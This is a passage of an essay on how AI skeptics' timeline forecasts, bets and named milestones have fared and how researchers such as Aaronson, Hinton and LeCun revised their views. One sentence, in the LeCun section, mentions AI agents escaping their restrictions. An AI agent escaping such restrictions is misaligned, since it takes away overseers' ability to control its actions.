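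These forecasts are informative when other people confidently expect the event sooner, as many did in 2018. Brooks keeps a list of twenty predictions about self-driving cars that major executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count, which uses his strict definition of self-driving, none has come true. His forecast about electric cars is easier to check. He said that they would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027, and critics called him a pessimist. Their share in 2025 was under 8.5%.

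Brooks has been less accurate in predicting when something *will* arrive. Across the three tables, five of his deadlines for a machine or service have now been settled. Two proved right, both for launching people into space. The other three were too optimistic: a second American company launching people into orbit by 2022, weekly suborbital tourist flights by 2026, and conversational agents in 2025.

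Brooks also grades his own forecasts, with no independent judge. He publishes his reasons, so readers can check them, but his grading still contains mistakes. In his 2018 post, he predicted that the first, more limited driverless taxi service would come no earlier than 2022. His tables since January 2022 list the date as 2021, even though he says he has never changed the text. The difference does not affect his verdict. In July 2026 he introduced his two newly settled space forecasts as correct, but a few paragraphs later he explained that he had been too optimistic about the weekly flights.

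Brooks's record is good evidence that robots and new forms of transport reach everyday use slowly, but much weaker evidence for his AGI date. Most of his predictions whose dates have passed concern physical machines or press opinion, and progress in language, the part of AI that moved fastest, surprised him.

### Bets with written terms

A bet avoids some of these problems because an opponent has to agree to the terms in advance. But few people will wait a century to be paid, so bets about AI have short deadlines. A skeptic who expects AGI in 2200 can lose such a bet, but winning it shows only that AGI did not arrive within a few years.

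In the oldest of the well-known bets, made in 2002, Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Each staked $10,000, with the winnings going to charity. Under their rules, three judges each interview the computer and three people by text, spending two hours with each. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must at least equal that of two of the three people.

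The bet runs until the end of 2029, but Kurzweil can win earlier if a machine passes. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, found that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when comparing it with a real person. The result favours Kurzweil, but the conversations lasted five minutes, which is too short to meet the bet's terms.

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, had a long record of winning public bets. In early 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on his labour economics midterm, he bet Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, that no AI would get an A on five out of six of his exams by January 2029. About two months later, GPT-4 got an A on a newer midterm. Caplan changed his mind about the technology, writing that AI enthusiasts had cried wolf for decades and that "GPT-4 is the wolf." The result did not settle the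 bet, which required As on five exams.

Gary Marcus has had trouble finding opponents. In 2022 Elon Musk said he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029, and Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it would not. Other people raised the offer to $500,000. Marcus proposed five tests, and AI had to pass at least three:

- explain what is happening in a film;
- answer questions about a novel reliably;
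- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description;
- turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

Musk never accepted Marcus's bet, but the tests are still useful because Marcus set them before anyone knew the results. However, an AI could pass three of them without being able to cook, so passing three would not by itself establish AGI.

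At the end of 2024 Marcus did find an opponent in Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI. They agreed on ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027. The loser gives up to $20,000 to a charity the winner chooses. The list keeps four of the five tests from 2022, drops the cooking test, and adds much harder ones, including writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel. Marcus could win even if AI does seven of the ten tasks, and a panel of judges will have to decide what counts as prize-worthy.

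## The obstacles skeptics named and what AI systems can now do

Skeptics often supported a distant date by naming something machines could not yet do, and those claims are easier to check than the dates. Ng named machine translation in 2015. Etzioni named a school science exam in 2016 and, in 2020, four warning signs that human-level AI was approaching. In *Can Machines Be Conscious?* (2008), the neuroscientists Koch and Tononi asked for a machine that could describe any picture as well as a person can. In 2016 researchers told the White House which achievements would suggest that AGI was getting close.

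Of the ten obstacles below, five have fallen, three have partly fallen and two still stand.

| Obstacle | Raised by | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Translating English into Chinese as well as people do | Ng, 2015 | Fell by 2025 |
| Eighth-grade science exam | Etzioni, 2016 | Fell in 2019, for multiple-choice questions without diagrams |
| Describing any picture as well as a person | Koch and Tononi, 2008 | Partly fallen; errors of perception remain |
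| Robot as good as a person at all routine housecleaning | White House report, 2016 | Stands |
| One method that works in many domains | White House report, 2016 | Fell, except for physical work |
| Transfer learning | White House report, 2016 | Fell, in the form described |
| Human-level driving | Etzioni, 2020 | Partly fallen |
| AI doctor | Etzioni, 2020 | Stands |
| Substantial conversation on a rich topic | Etzioni, 2020 | Fell by 2023 |
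| Machines that formulate their own learning problems | Etzioni, 2020 | Partly fallen |

### Translation

In his interview with Splinter, Ng gave poor English-to-Chinese translation as evidence that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms".

Three years later, Microsoft announced success in the opposite direction. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) reported that their neural network matched professional translators on a standard set of news stories and clearly beat non-professionals recruited online. The test covered only news and one pair of languages.

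Better evidence comes from WMT, an annual translation contest in which annotators score the machines' output alongside a human translation. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) found that the human version came first in five of the six language pairs it examined from 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three from 2024. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reported the 2025 results for Ng's example, translation from English into Chinese. The human translation scored 82.1 out of 100, and ten systems scored higher, the best of them 88.4. Five of those ten were general-purpose language models, such as Claude 4 and GPT-4.1.

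The organisers had also made the test harder. They gave the systems whole documents, all originally written in the source language, and for news, speech and social media they chose passages that a program rated as difficult.

The human translations set a moderately high standard. Professionals wrote them, but without the checking a published novel or sworn legal translation would get. Kim and colleagues found at least one marked error in 19% to 87% of the segments, depending on the languages. Kocmi and colleagues add that annotators may simply prefer the machines' style. People still do better in some languages. In 2025 the human translation was in the top group for six of the 15 language pairs that had one, and from English into Icelandic it scored 87.5 against 77.6 for the best machine.

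Machine translation remains weakest for languages with little text to learn from. Translations into Maasai were mostly unusable, and systems often produced Swahili instead. Even the human translation into Maasai scored below 10, so those scores are a poor way to compare people and machines. A comparison in the *Proceedings of the 26th Annual Conference* of the European Association for Machine Translation found that, when data was very scarce, systems adapted to the task still did better overall than Google's Gemini Pro, though Gemini Pro beat them in six of 14 languages.

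Ng was right that people learn languages very differently from machines, and this is still true. Language models overcame the shortage of parallel text by learning mostly from ordinary text in each language, and they train on far more of it than anyone could read in a lifetime. But Ng was wrong to treat poor translation as a sign that machines needed to learn more like people. They reached professional quality without doing so, at least in languages with plenty of text.

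### The eighth-grade science exam

From October 2015 to February 2016, Etzioni's institute ran a contest for programs that answer multiple-choice science questions written for 13- and 14-year-olds. *Moving Beyond the Turing Test with the Allen AI Science Challenge* (Schoenick, Clark and colleagues, 2016) reports that 780 teams took part and 170 submitted a final program. *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition* (Carmichael, 2016) puts the number of teams at 8,000, which seems to be a mistake.

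Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. A simple search of Wikipedia scored 40.7%, and the winning program scored 59.31%. Its designer, Chaim Linhart, combined searches of textbooks, study guides and Wikipedia with clues such as the length of the answers. He estimated that the searches alone would have scored up to 55%. They worked for questions such as how many chromosomes a human cell contains, but were less use for explaining how a city could encourage people to save energy. (The answer was to lower bus and subway fares.)

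According to Schoenick and colleagues, all three prize-winners thought that a score of 80% or more would require reasoning with scientific knowledge, and that such reasoning was the key to showing "what might be considered true artificial intelligence".

Three and a half years later, a system called Aristo scored 91.6% on questions from New York State's eighth-grade science exam and over 83% on twelfth-grade questions, according to *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2019). The contest had used questions from commercial suppliers, so the tests were similar but not the same. Aristo combined eight programs that used search, statistics, explicit reasoning or language models. The language models, BERT and RoBERTa, contributed most of the improvement.

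Clark and colleagues checked for several kinds of false success:

- Exams from 2017 to 2019, which did not exist when the project started, gave an average of 93.3% for eighth grade.
- A version of the system that saw only the answer options, without the questions, scored about 38% across all the test sets.
- Adding four more wrong options, chosen because they fooled the system, lowered scores by only about 10%, after retraining.

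These checks make it unlikely that Aristo had memorised the answers or exploited careless wording. But it attempted only multiple-choice questions without diagrams, which make up about a quarter of the eighth-grade exam. Its designers did not claim that it answered questions as a person would.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had foreseen the problem of interpretation. In *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2014), he pointed out that exams leave out whatever is obvious to people, because there is no point in testing students on it. A machine may lack that knowledge. The prize-winners were right that search would not be enough, but Aristo got well past 80% without being able to hold a conversation about the questions it answered, such as those on melting iron, and nobody mistook it for a general intelligence.

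### Describing a picture

Koch and Tononi illustrated their test with a frame from the film *Repo Man*. A machine should be able to report that the frame shows a robbery in a liquor store, say which objects are present and which are missing (there is no getaway car), and explain that one man has his hands up because the other is pointing a gun at him. To be judged as conscious as a person, it had to do this for any scene, well enough that a human judge could not tell its answers from a person's.

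Koch and Tononi wrote that no program came close. They expected software to label thousands of common objects "very soon", but they thought it would miss the robbery unless a programmer had written a rule linking a man, a gun and a terrified customer. Such a rule might raise a false alarm when a five-year-old walked in with a toy pistol.

No programmer had to write that rule. Since 2023 general-purpose language models have accepted pictures as well as text, and they can explain an ordinary scene like this one in a few sentences, but they are not yet as reliable as people. In November 2026 Kelly and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy, and tested 18 models on it. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models longer to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. AI systems have therefore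 not met Koch and Tononi's demand for human-level performance on every possible scene.

Whether passing the test would show consciousness is a separate question. Their test came from a theory that consciousness depends on how much information a system integrates. A camera's sensor can record an enormous number of patterns, but each of its light detectors works independently, so according to the theory it experiences nothing. Interpreting a whole scene seemed to require integration. In their 2011 Scientific American article *A Test for Consciousness*, they went further and said that only a conscious machine could show a subjective understanding of whether a photographed scene was right or wrong.

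Three years later, Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, concluded from the same theory that computers "would experience next to nothing", even if they ran faithful simulations of a human brain. If so, a computer could describe every picture perfectly without being conscious, and the test cannot detect consciousness in the machines most likely to take it. The progress since 2008 is good evidence that AI has improved at image understanding, which they had called one of AI's great unsolved problems, but it is very little evidence about whether computers are conscious.

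### The White House milestones

In 2016 President Obama said there was "some prudence" in thinking about benchmarks that would show general intelligence "developing on the horizon", and he hoped they would let future generations see it coming. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* quotes this remark alongside the three kinds of milestone that researchers suggested to his officials.

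One obstacle skeptics named was succeeding at broader, less structured tasks, such as cleaning a house as capably as a person does. Brooks's latest review of home robots shows that no robot can do this.

The researchers also suggested that AI's separate methods would gradually merge until one could handle areas that had previously needed several. This has largely happened for work on a computer, where the same models now translate, write software, interpret images and prove theorems. They have also begun to move into specialised science. In November 2026 OpenAI reported, in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, that its general-purpose models could design new proteins, though specialised models still helped supply sequences and choose candidates.

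Their third suggestion was progress on particular technical problems, most often transfer learning, which means using what a system learned on one task to do another. They imagined a model that learned to translate English into Spanish and then used that knowledge to learn much more quickly how to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian. A version of this was routine by 2019. Aristo's designers took a language model trained on general text, trained it further on reading-comprehension questions unrelated to science, and only then gave it science questions. Current chatbots can do all the tasks in the White House example without retraining.

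Transfer still fails in some important cases. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that training meant to shape a model's character often changes its behaviour only in narrow contexts. But the milestone researchers described in 2016 concerned how quickly AI learns new tasks, and AI has passed it.

This milestone came closer than the science exam to measuring generality. In a comment to the White House, reproduced by MIRI, the AI association AAAI complained that Watson and AlphaGo had given people a "false perception" that AI had general, transferable intelligence. AAAI was right about both programs, because each was built for a narrow purpose, but its complaint applies much less to a model that can do hundreds of unrelated tasks.

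### Etzioni's warning signs

Etzioni proposed his four signs in a 2020 article, which *Response to Oren Etzioni* reproduces in full with a critic's objections. Etzioni compared the signs to canaries in a coal mine, whose collapse would warn of coming breakthroughs, and said they showed how far away human-level AI was.

Conversation was the first sign to appear. Etzioni told Amazon's assistant Alexa that his trophy did not fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do. Alexa replied, "I don't know that one." The example came from the Winograd schemas, pairs of sentences in which a reader needs common sense to work out what a word like "it" refers to. According to *The Meta-Turing Test* (2022), the best program in a 2016 contest based on these schemas scored 58%, short of the 90% needed to win the prize. A commenter on Etzioni's article noted that GPT-2, a 2019 language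 model, had already raised the best score on such questions from 63% to 71%, compared with about 92% for people.

In October 2020 Etzioni told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the AI of the day reminded him of a 1950s theorem-proving program, which was remarkable but far short of true intelligence. Within about three years, chatbots could hold a substantial conversation on almost any topic.

Fooling judges is a poorer measure of this ability. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that developers have optimised their systems for "a very simple version" of Turing's test, in which people do badly. A perfect imitation of a person should win only half the time, so the judges who usually took GPT-4.5 for the human were presumably responding to something other than intelligence. Etzioni had asked for a rich conversation, not for a system that could pass as human, so the sign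 he named has appeared whatever one thinks of the Turing test.

Whether AI has met Etzioni's test for driving is harder to settle. He worried about unusual situations, such as a person in a wheelchair crossing the street, and said the test would be met only when cars drove at a human level. Waymo's taxis have achieved much of what he described, though only in certain cities and with occasional remote help.

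His AI doctor would have to interview patients, consider complications, consult colleagues and handle unexpected problems as well as human doctors do. Chatbots can talk with patients and discuss a diagnosis, but no AI system does the whole job, so this sign has not yet been met. It is demanding because a system would need many different skills and would have to combine them reliably.

Etzioni's first sign was the automatic formulation of learning problems. For example, a teenager who wants independence decides to learn to drive, plans lessons, notices that parallel parking needs work, and uses the instructor's comments to improve. He wrote that machines could not "even remotely" do any of this. The critic, who wanted preparations for AGI to start immediately, agreed that this sign would mean AGI was probably very close, and guessed that it would not appear within ten years.

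By October 2026, AI systems had done much of this in AI research itself. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended research tasks. It designed the experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a fixed coding program ran them. Compared with the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts, it used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently. The work included setting specific targets, gathering data and learning from the results. People still chose the tasks, and nothing in the study corresponds to the teenager's own reason for wanting to drive.

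### One family of methods

AI systems overcame several of these obstacles within a few years of each other by using the same technique. A language model learns by predicting missing or upcoming words in an enormous collection of text. That text includes translations, explanations of science and conversations, so a network that gets better at prediction tends to improve at all three. Developers found they could keep reducing prediction errors with larger networks, more text and more computing power. They extended the approach to pictures by training networks on images together with text.

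Aristo shows a small part of this process. Its designers had spent years on search, hand-built reasoning and other methods before language models became its main method. Replacing BERT with RoBERTa then required little new engineering, since RoBERTa was an improved version of the same model trained on much more text.

The methods did change after 2015. Researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 and soon began training one large model on general text before adapting it to particular tasks. Later they used human feedback to make models follow instructions, and then trained them to reason at length on problems whose answers a computer could check. Someone defending Ng could fairly call these "significantly different algorithms". But today's systems, like Ng's, are still neural networks that learn by making many small adjustments to their connections, and the first of the new methods came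 two years after his interview.

The obstacles had a common solution, so overcoming all five does not provide five independent pieces of evidence that AGI is near. Most of them also required less general ability than the people who named them had supposed. Anyone who picks a milestone as a warning sign has to guess what a machine would need to reach it, and one person's guess can easily be wrong. Cremer and Whittlestone (2024), in *Artificial Canaries*, propose having many experts map how each milestone depends on others. This would expose assumptions such as the belief that high exam scores require human-like reasoning, though the experts' guesses could still be wrong.

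The breadth of a single system's abilities is more informative than any one score. Aristo could answer exam questions but do little else. A model that can pass the same exam, translate the questions into Chinese and write a program to mark the answers is much closer to what skeptics in 2016 meant by general intelligence.

### The strongest results and the shortfalls

The most impressive results of 2026 are in mathematics. On 18 October, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof that month in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, along with a computer-checked version. The proof also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room a needle needs to turn around. Mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025. In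 November, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed, also with the help of AI. Armstrong and Sotala had used the hypothesis as an example of a problem where nobody could predict when it would be solved. In December, GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* that another OpenAI model had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology.

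AI agents also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, Anthropic reported in October that Claude had written computer-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 software libraries. People once spent 20 years of combined work verifying the core of a single operating system, though they proved far more about it than Claude did about each library.

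AI systems are less impressive at ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of them. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The success rate rose sixteenfold in about a year, but the best agent still falls short on most projects.

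Epoch AI set a higher standard in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also from November. Its staff graded six recent models by hand on tasks from their own jobs, and no model met the standard they expect of an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard and Fable 5.2 82%, though two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings.

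A likely reason for the contrast is that a computer can check a proof or run a program. This lets developers train models on very large numbers of such problems, and it lets a model discard failed attempts until one works. Nobody has an automatic test for whether a research report emphasises the right finding. But the gap in paid work is closing quickly, so it is weak evidence for a timeline of centuries.

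Inconsistency is another problem. The five best models in Kelly and colleagues' test answered 96% to 98% of the easy questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly different versions of a question. The test drew its questions from those that some model had already got wrong, so it overstates the error rate in ordinary use. Still, small error rates matter in long jobs. A worker who gets each step right 97% of the time has only a 54% chance of getting 20 independent steps all right (0.97<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.54), unless they notice and correct their errors.

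Physical work remains the largest gap. Robots have no equivalent of the huge store of text that language models learned from, and a robot's mistake in a kitchen can break something. The Remote Labor Index includes only work that a freelancer can deliver by computer, so even a score of 100% would not show that AI can do housecleaning, nursing or most construction.

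## What the same people said later

People who give different dates for human-level AI may also differ in expertise, temperament and definitions. Comparing one person's earlier and later estimates removes most of those differences, although several people also changed what they were forecasting. Four of the eight people in the table said in 2023 that advanced AI might be much closer than they had thought. Yann LeCun's estimates became shorter and then apparently longer, and the other three people kept long timelines or gave dates that are hard to compare.

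| Name | Earlier estimate | Later estimate | Years between | What the estimates were for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Aaronson | 2008: "many more centuries or millennia" | 2023: no date, but he should have taken the next decade seriously | 15 | Human-level AI; then AI that transforms civilisation |
| Douglas Hofstadter | 2008: not in the next couple of centuries | 2023: perhaps 5 years, perhaps 20, perhaps no idea | 15 | A singularity; then AI that eclipses people |
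| Geoffrey Hinton | 2018: 10 to 100 years | 2023: 5 to 20 years | 5 | A two-hour conversation at human level; then AI smarter than people |
| Yoshua Bengio | Before 2023: decades or even centuries | 2023: a few years or decades | Unclear; he recalled the earlier view in 2023 | Human-level AI |
| Yann LeCun | 2018: 50 or 100 years | 2026: "possibly not" in his lifetime | 8 | AGI; then AI that surpasses people |
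| Andrew Ng | 2015: maybe hundreds of years, maybe thousands | 2024: many decades | 9 | AI that turns evil; then AI that can do any intellectual task a person can |
| Gary Marcus | 2017: 20 to 50 years | Forecast for 2026: not in 2026 or 2027 | About 8 | Machines as capable as the brain; then AGI |
| Rodney Brooks | 2008: 10 years or 100 | 2018: even odds by 2200 | 10 | The basic abilities an AGI needs; then AGI itself |

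### Aaronson's account of his mistake

In 2009, a year after his blog post on the singularity, Aaronson recorded a conversation with Yudkowsky. He said he knew of no principle that ruled out superhuman AI, but that his "uncertainty was in the exponent" and it might plausibly take thousands of years. He repeated this when Yudkowsky expressed disbelief. In December 2023, people worried about AI found the recording and ridiculed him for it. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson replied that he had been wrong not to think harder about AI transforming civilisation "within the next decade", and that he went over the mistake every day.

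Aaronson defended his younger self mainly by saying that hardly anyone had foreseen what neural networks began to do around 2012. He had taken several AI courses between 1998 and 2003 and knew that most experts did not expect it. Yudkowsky had not expected it either. Aaronson recalled that Yudkowsky thought someone would discover a revolutionary key to AI, whereas the progress came from making neural networks bigger. Kurzweil had come closest, but his other predictions were so precise that Aaronson could not believe they came from a sound method. Even with hindsight, Aaronson knew of no principle that should have led him to the right answer, since nobody understands deep learning well enough to say which abilities will appear at which scale.

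Several experts who commented on the post said they had been just as surprised. Ernest Davis, who had warned in 2014 about reading too much into exam scores, had not seen the boom coming in 2010, 2016 or even 2019. Misha Belkin, a machine learning theorist, wrote that in 2010 researchers thought they understood the theory of learning reasonably well, and that this theory implied such progress was impossible with any method in the foreseeable future. He had thought radically new methods might take 100 or 1,000 years. He concluded that the field had overestimated both its theory and the complexity of human intelligence.

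The defence is weaker on Kurzweil. Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook with Stuart Russell, commented that Kurzweil's predictions often seemed to rest on little more than extending exponential curves, but had turned out better than Norvig's own. Over the years he had come to lean towards Kurzweil's side. In 2009 everyone could see that computing power was growing, but few people could justify the belief that more of it would produce more intelligence.

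In 2014 it struck Aaronson that someone could build a far better chatbot by training it on all the text on the internet. He wondered why the experts weren't trying this and assumed they had a good reason. Researchers at the time had neither the transformer nor enough computing power to make the idea work well, but within about five years they had both.

In the post, he explained that he had thought "for all I know, thousands of years" was a statement of extreme uncertainty. In practice, he wrote, he had demanded proof from people who expected dramatic change but not from people who expected things to go on as before. He compared this to how most of the world reacted to COVID in early 2020. He concluded that ignorance about the future is no excuse for behaving as if it will resemble the present.

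His stated uncertainty was far from a prediction of centuries. Being uncertain about the exponent means being unsure how many zeros the answer has. Suppose someone thinks human-level AI is between 10 and 10,000 years away, and spreads their probability evenly over the exponent, from 1 to 4. They then give it a one in three chance of arriving within a century, and about a one in six chance within 30 years (log<sub>10</sub> 3 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.16). That person can honestly say it might take thousands of years, but only if they also take seriously the chance that it arrives in the next few decades. Yudkowsky had made much the same objection in 2008.

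Aaronson did not replace his old estimate with a new one, and he wondered whether he should stop making predictions at all. He had become convinced during the pandemic that a revolution in AI was imminent, and he later took a job at OpenAI, where he spent two years working on the theory of AI safety. He took the job before he announced his change of mind, which is better evidence that the change was real than an apology under pressure.

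Aaronson's skepticism served him better in his own field, quantum computing. Earlier in 2023, he wrote in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that events had "proven many naysayers wrong about AI" but had largely proved him right about that field, where he had spent years countering exaggerated claims. He thought the two differed because a quantum computer is useless until it beats the best ordinary computer at some practical problem, while an AI that writes only as well as an average person already changes the world. He suspected that many of his colleagues had heard so many broken promises about AI that they could no longer tell when one was being kept.

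Some readers denied that he had made a mistake. The first to comment, Mark Srednicki, said that radical uncertainty was still the right position and that nothing he had seen suggested human-level AI was close. He proposed testing whether an AI given only elementary facts could find the "elementary" proof of the prime number theorem, which describes how prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. He added that ChatGPT had not even learned to multiply. By late 2026, AI was proving research conjectures that had been open for decades. This does not strictly pass Srednicki's test, because current models were trained on the proof, but it removes most of the reason for the test.

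### Hofstadter, Hinton and Bengio

In *Doug Hofstadter*, a 2023 podcast interview, Hofstadter told Kim that he had once expected it to take hundreds of years for a computer to come anywhere near a human mind. He had learned to program around 1960, when a single typing error could ruin a program, and the goal of making such rigid machines behave fluidly seemed "infinitely far away". He believed it was possible in principle but was not worried, because it seemed so remote. Then computers beat the best players at chess and Go, learned to translate, answered difficult questions and wrote poetry. When people asked him how soon machines would eclipse humanity, part of him now thought five years, part thought 20, and part had no idea.

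One of his reasons came from the theory in his books that a self arises from loops, in which a system represents and refers to itself. Language models surprised him because signals pass through the network in only one direction, and he would never have expected depth to come from that. He may have overstated the contrast, since each word a chatbot produces is fed back into the network before it produces the next, which is a kind of loop. But he had found evidence against a theory he had held for decades, and he admitted that the human mind might be less complex than he had imagined.

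Hofstadter is also a clear case of someone who was calm about AI only because he thought it was distant. He told Kim that if machines overtook people over hundreds of years, "that might be okay". Once he thought it could happen within a few years, the prospect terrified him and he thought about it every day.

Hinton changed his mind at about the same time. In May 2023 he told the *New York Times* that he had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or even longer, and that he no longer thought so. That month he posted a new estimate of 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence". Counting from the year of each forecast, his 2018 range ran from 2028 to 2118 and his new one from 2028 to 2043. The new forecast was also for something harder than the two-hour conversation he had discussed with Ford in 2018.

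Hamilton (2023), in *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter*, summarises Hinton's reasons. The human brain has about 100 trillion connections, and Hinton estimated that the technology behind ChatGPT has between 500 billion and a trillion. Yet he said GPT-4 knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person, so perhaps it had a better way of learning than the brain does. Copies of a digital system can also share what they learn almost instantly, which people cannot do.

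Ng had drawn the opposite conclusion from a similar comparison in 2015. He noticed that machines needed vastly more text than people to learn a language and inferred that they lacked some essential idea, whereas Hinton noticed that they stored vastly more knowledge in fewer connections. Both observations were true, but neither settles which way of learning is better overall, because language models use data much less efficiently than people do and may use connections more efficiently. Hinton's comparison does show why a machine that needs more data than people do could still overtake them, provided that someone can supply enough of it.

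Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun for their work on deep learning. In July 2023, he told a US Senate subcommittee that he and many other leading researchers had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could come within a few years or decades. Both ranges include decades, so the important change was that they now considered a few years a serious possibility.

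### LeCun's changing estimates

LeCun told Ford in 2018 that AGI might take 50 or 100 years, but his later estimates were much shorter. International Business Times UK's *AI Will Take "Decades" to Reach Human-Level Intelligence, Says Godfather of AI* reported his estimate around 2023. In 2024 he thought a new approach could reach AGI in about a decade. Soon after OpenAI announced its o3 model that December, he said that AGI was not centuries or even decades away but would still take several years, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief LeCun says next-gen AI needs emotions to set goals*.

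LeCun sounded more cautious in February 2026. In a session transcribed in Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026), the moderator asked whether people would create the smartest mind humanity had ever known within their lifetimes. LeCun answered, "Maybe in the lifetime of some people here, possibly not in mine." He was 65, so he evidently thought it could take more than 20 years. Part of the difference may come from the question, which was about machines that surpass people rather than match them. He also rejected the term AGI, arguing that human intelligence is itself specialised, and he expected steady progress with no single moment of arrival.

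His main reason for expecting a wait has hardly changed since 2018. He thinks a machine needs a "world model", an internal picture of how things behave that lets it predict the results of its actions and handle unfamiliar situations. Babies build one by watching and then touching things. He thinks language models mostly retrieve and compress what people have already written. He pointed out that AI can pass the bar exam and win mathematics contests but cannot learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, as a 17-year-old can. In April he told an audience at Brown University (2026) that it was "complete BS" to count on language models reaching human-level intelligence.

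This is a reasonable argument, and the state of home robots supports it. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports another claim of LeCun's, from a conference in July, that a young child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. That claim is harder to assess. Much of what a child sees is repetitive, and children born blind also learn how the world works. LeCun has money at stake, having raised about $1 billion for a company that builds world models, but the people who disagree with him at OpenAI and Anthropic have at least as much at stake.

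LeCun has also had to allow for more exceptions. In February he said that language models went beyond retrieval in a few areas, such as writing code and "maybe" some kinds of mathematics. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (Park, 2026) reports that by 12 October he was telling reporters in Seoul, without the "maybe", that current AI only reproduces existing human knowledge except in mathematics and software development. Both exceptions involve manipulating symbols, so they fit his theory, but they cover a large part of AI researchers' daily work.

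LeCun's lack of alarm does not seem to depend on any of these dates. Unlike Hofstadter, who became alarmed when his timeline shortened, LeCun stayed calm even when he thought AGI was only several years away. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, describes him as the only one of the three Turing Award winners who is not deeply concerned about AI's risks. LeCun says badly designed systems caused the recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their restrictions, and he calls the incidents "totally preventable".

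### Ng, Marcus and Brooks

Ng's estimate has probably shortened too. In 2015 he spoke of hundreds or thousands of years, and in 2024 he said "many decades", using a strict definition of AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The first statement isn't directly comparable because it was about AI that turns evil, but he had also described general intelligence itself as centuries away.

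Ng's conclusion stayed the same. In December 2023 he told a US Senate forum that the chance of AI causing human extinction was roughly one in 10 million over a century (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). In September 2026, Constantin reports, he called warnings of extinction "much more science fiction than science" and said that AI companies were spreading them to get publicity and influence regulation. He gave no new date for AGI.

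If AGI is decades away, distance alone cannot justify a figure that low. Even if Ng gave AGI only a 10% chance of arriving within the century, he would have to put the chance of extinction if it arrived at no more than one in a million. He may have good reasons to be that confident, but they would have to be reasons to think that people can control AGI, not that it is far off, so the comparison with Mars no longer supports his argument.

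Marcus has changed his dates least. In 2017, he told IEEE Spectrum that machines as capable as the brain could be 20 to 50 years away (2037 to 2067). In his predictions for 2026, he wrote that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. This fits his earlier forecast, but it would also fit AGI arriving in 2028, so we can infer little from it about his current median date. He argued that language models still made things up, that agents were unreliable, and that making models larger was bringing diminishing returns. He also expected humanoid home robots to remain "all demo and very little product".

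By December 2026, some of Marcus's reasons had held up better than others. He was right about home robots, and even the best models were still inconsistent on easy questions. His view that progress was slowing looked much weaker after the year's results in mathematics and freelance work, though he could reply that new training methods, as well as larger models, contributed to these results. He had counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct, but he expected to do less well in 2026 because he thought the field had become more open to new ideas.

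Brooks is the only person in the table whose later date is clearly further away than his earlier one. He gave it in 2018, before any of the advances that changed Hofstadter's and Hinton's minds. AGI is not on his list of dated predictions, so he has never had to reconsider 2200 in his yearly reviews. Home robots are still as limited as he expected, but he admits that language models surprised him, and that is a reason to widen the estimate.

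### Surprise and stubbornness

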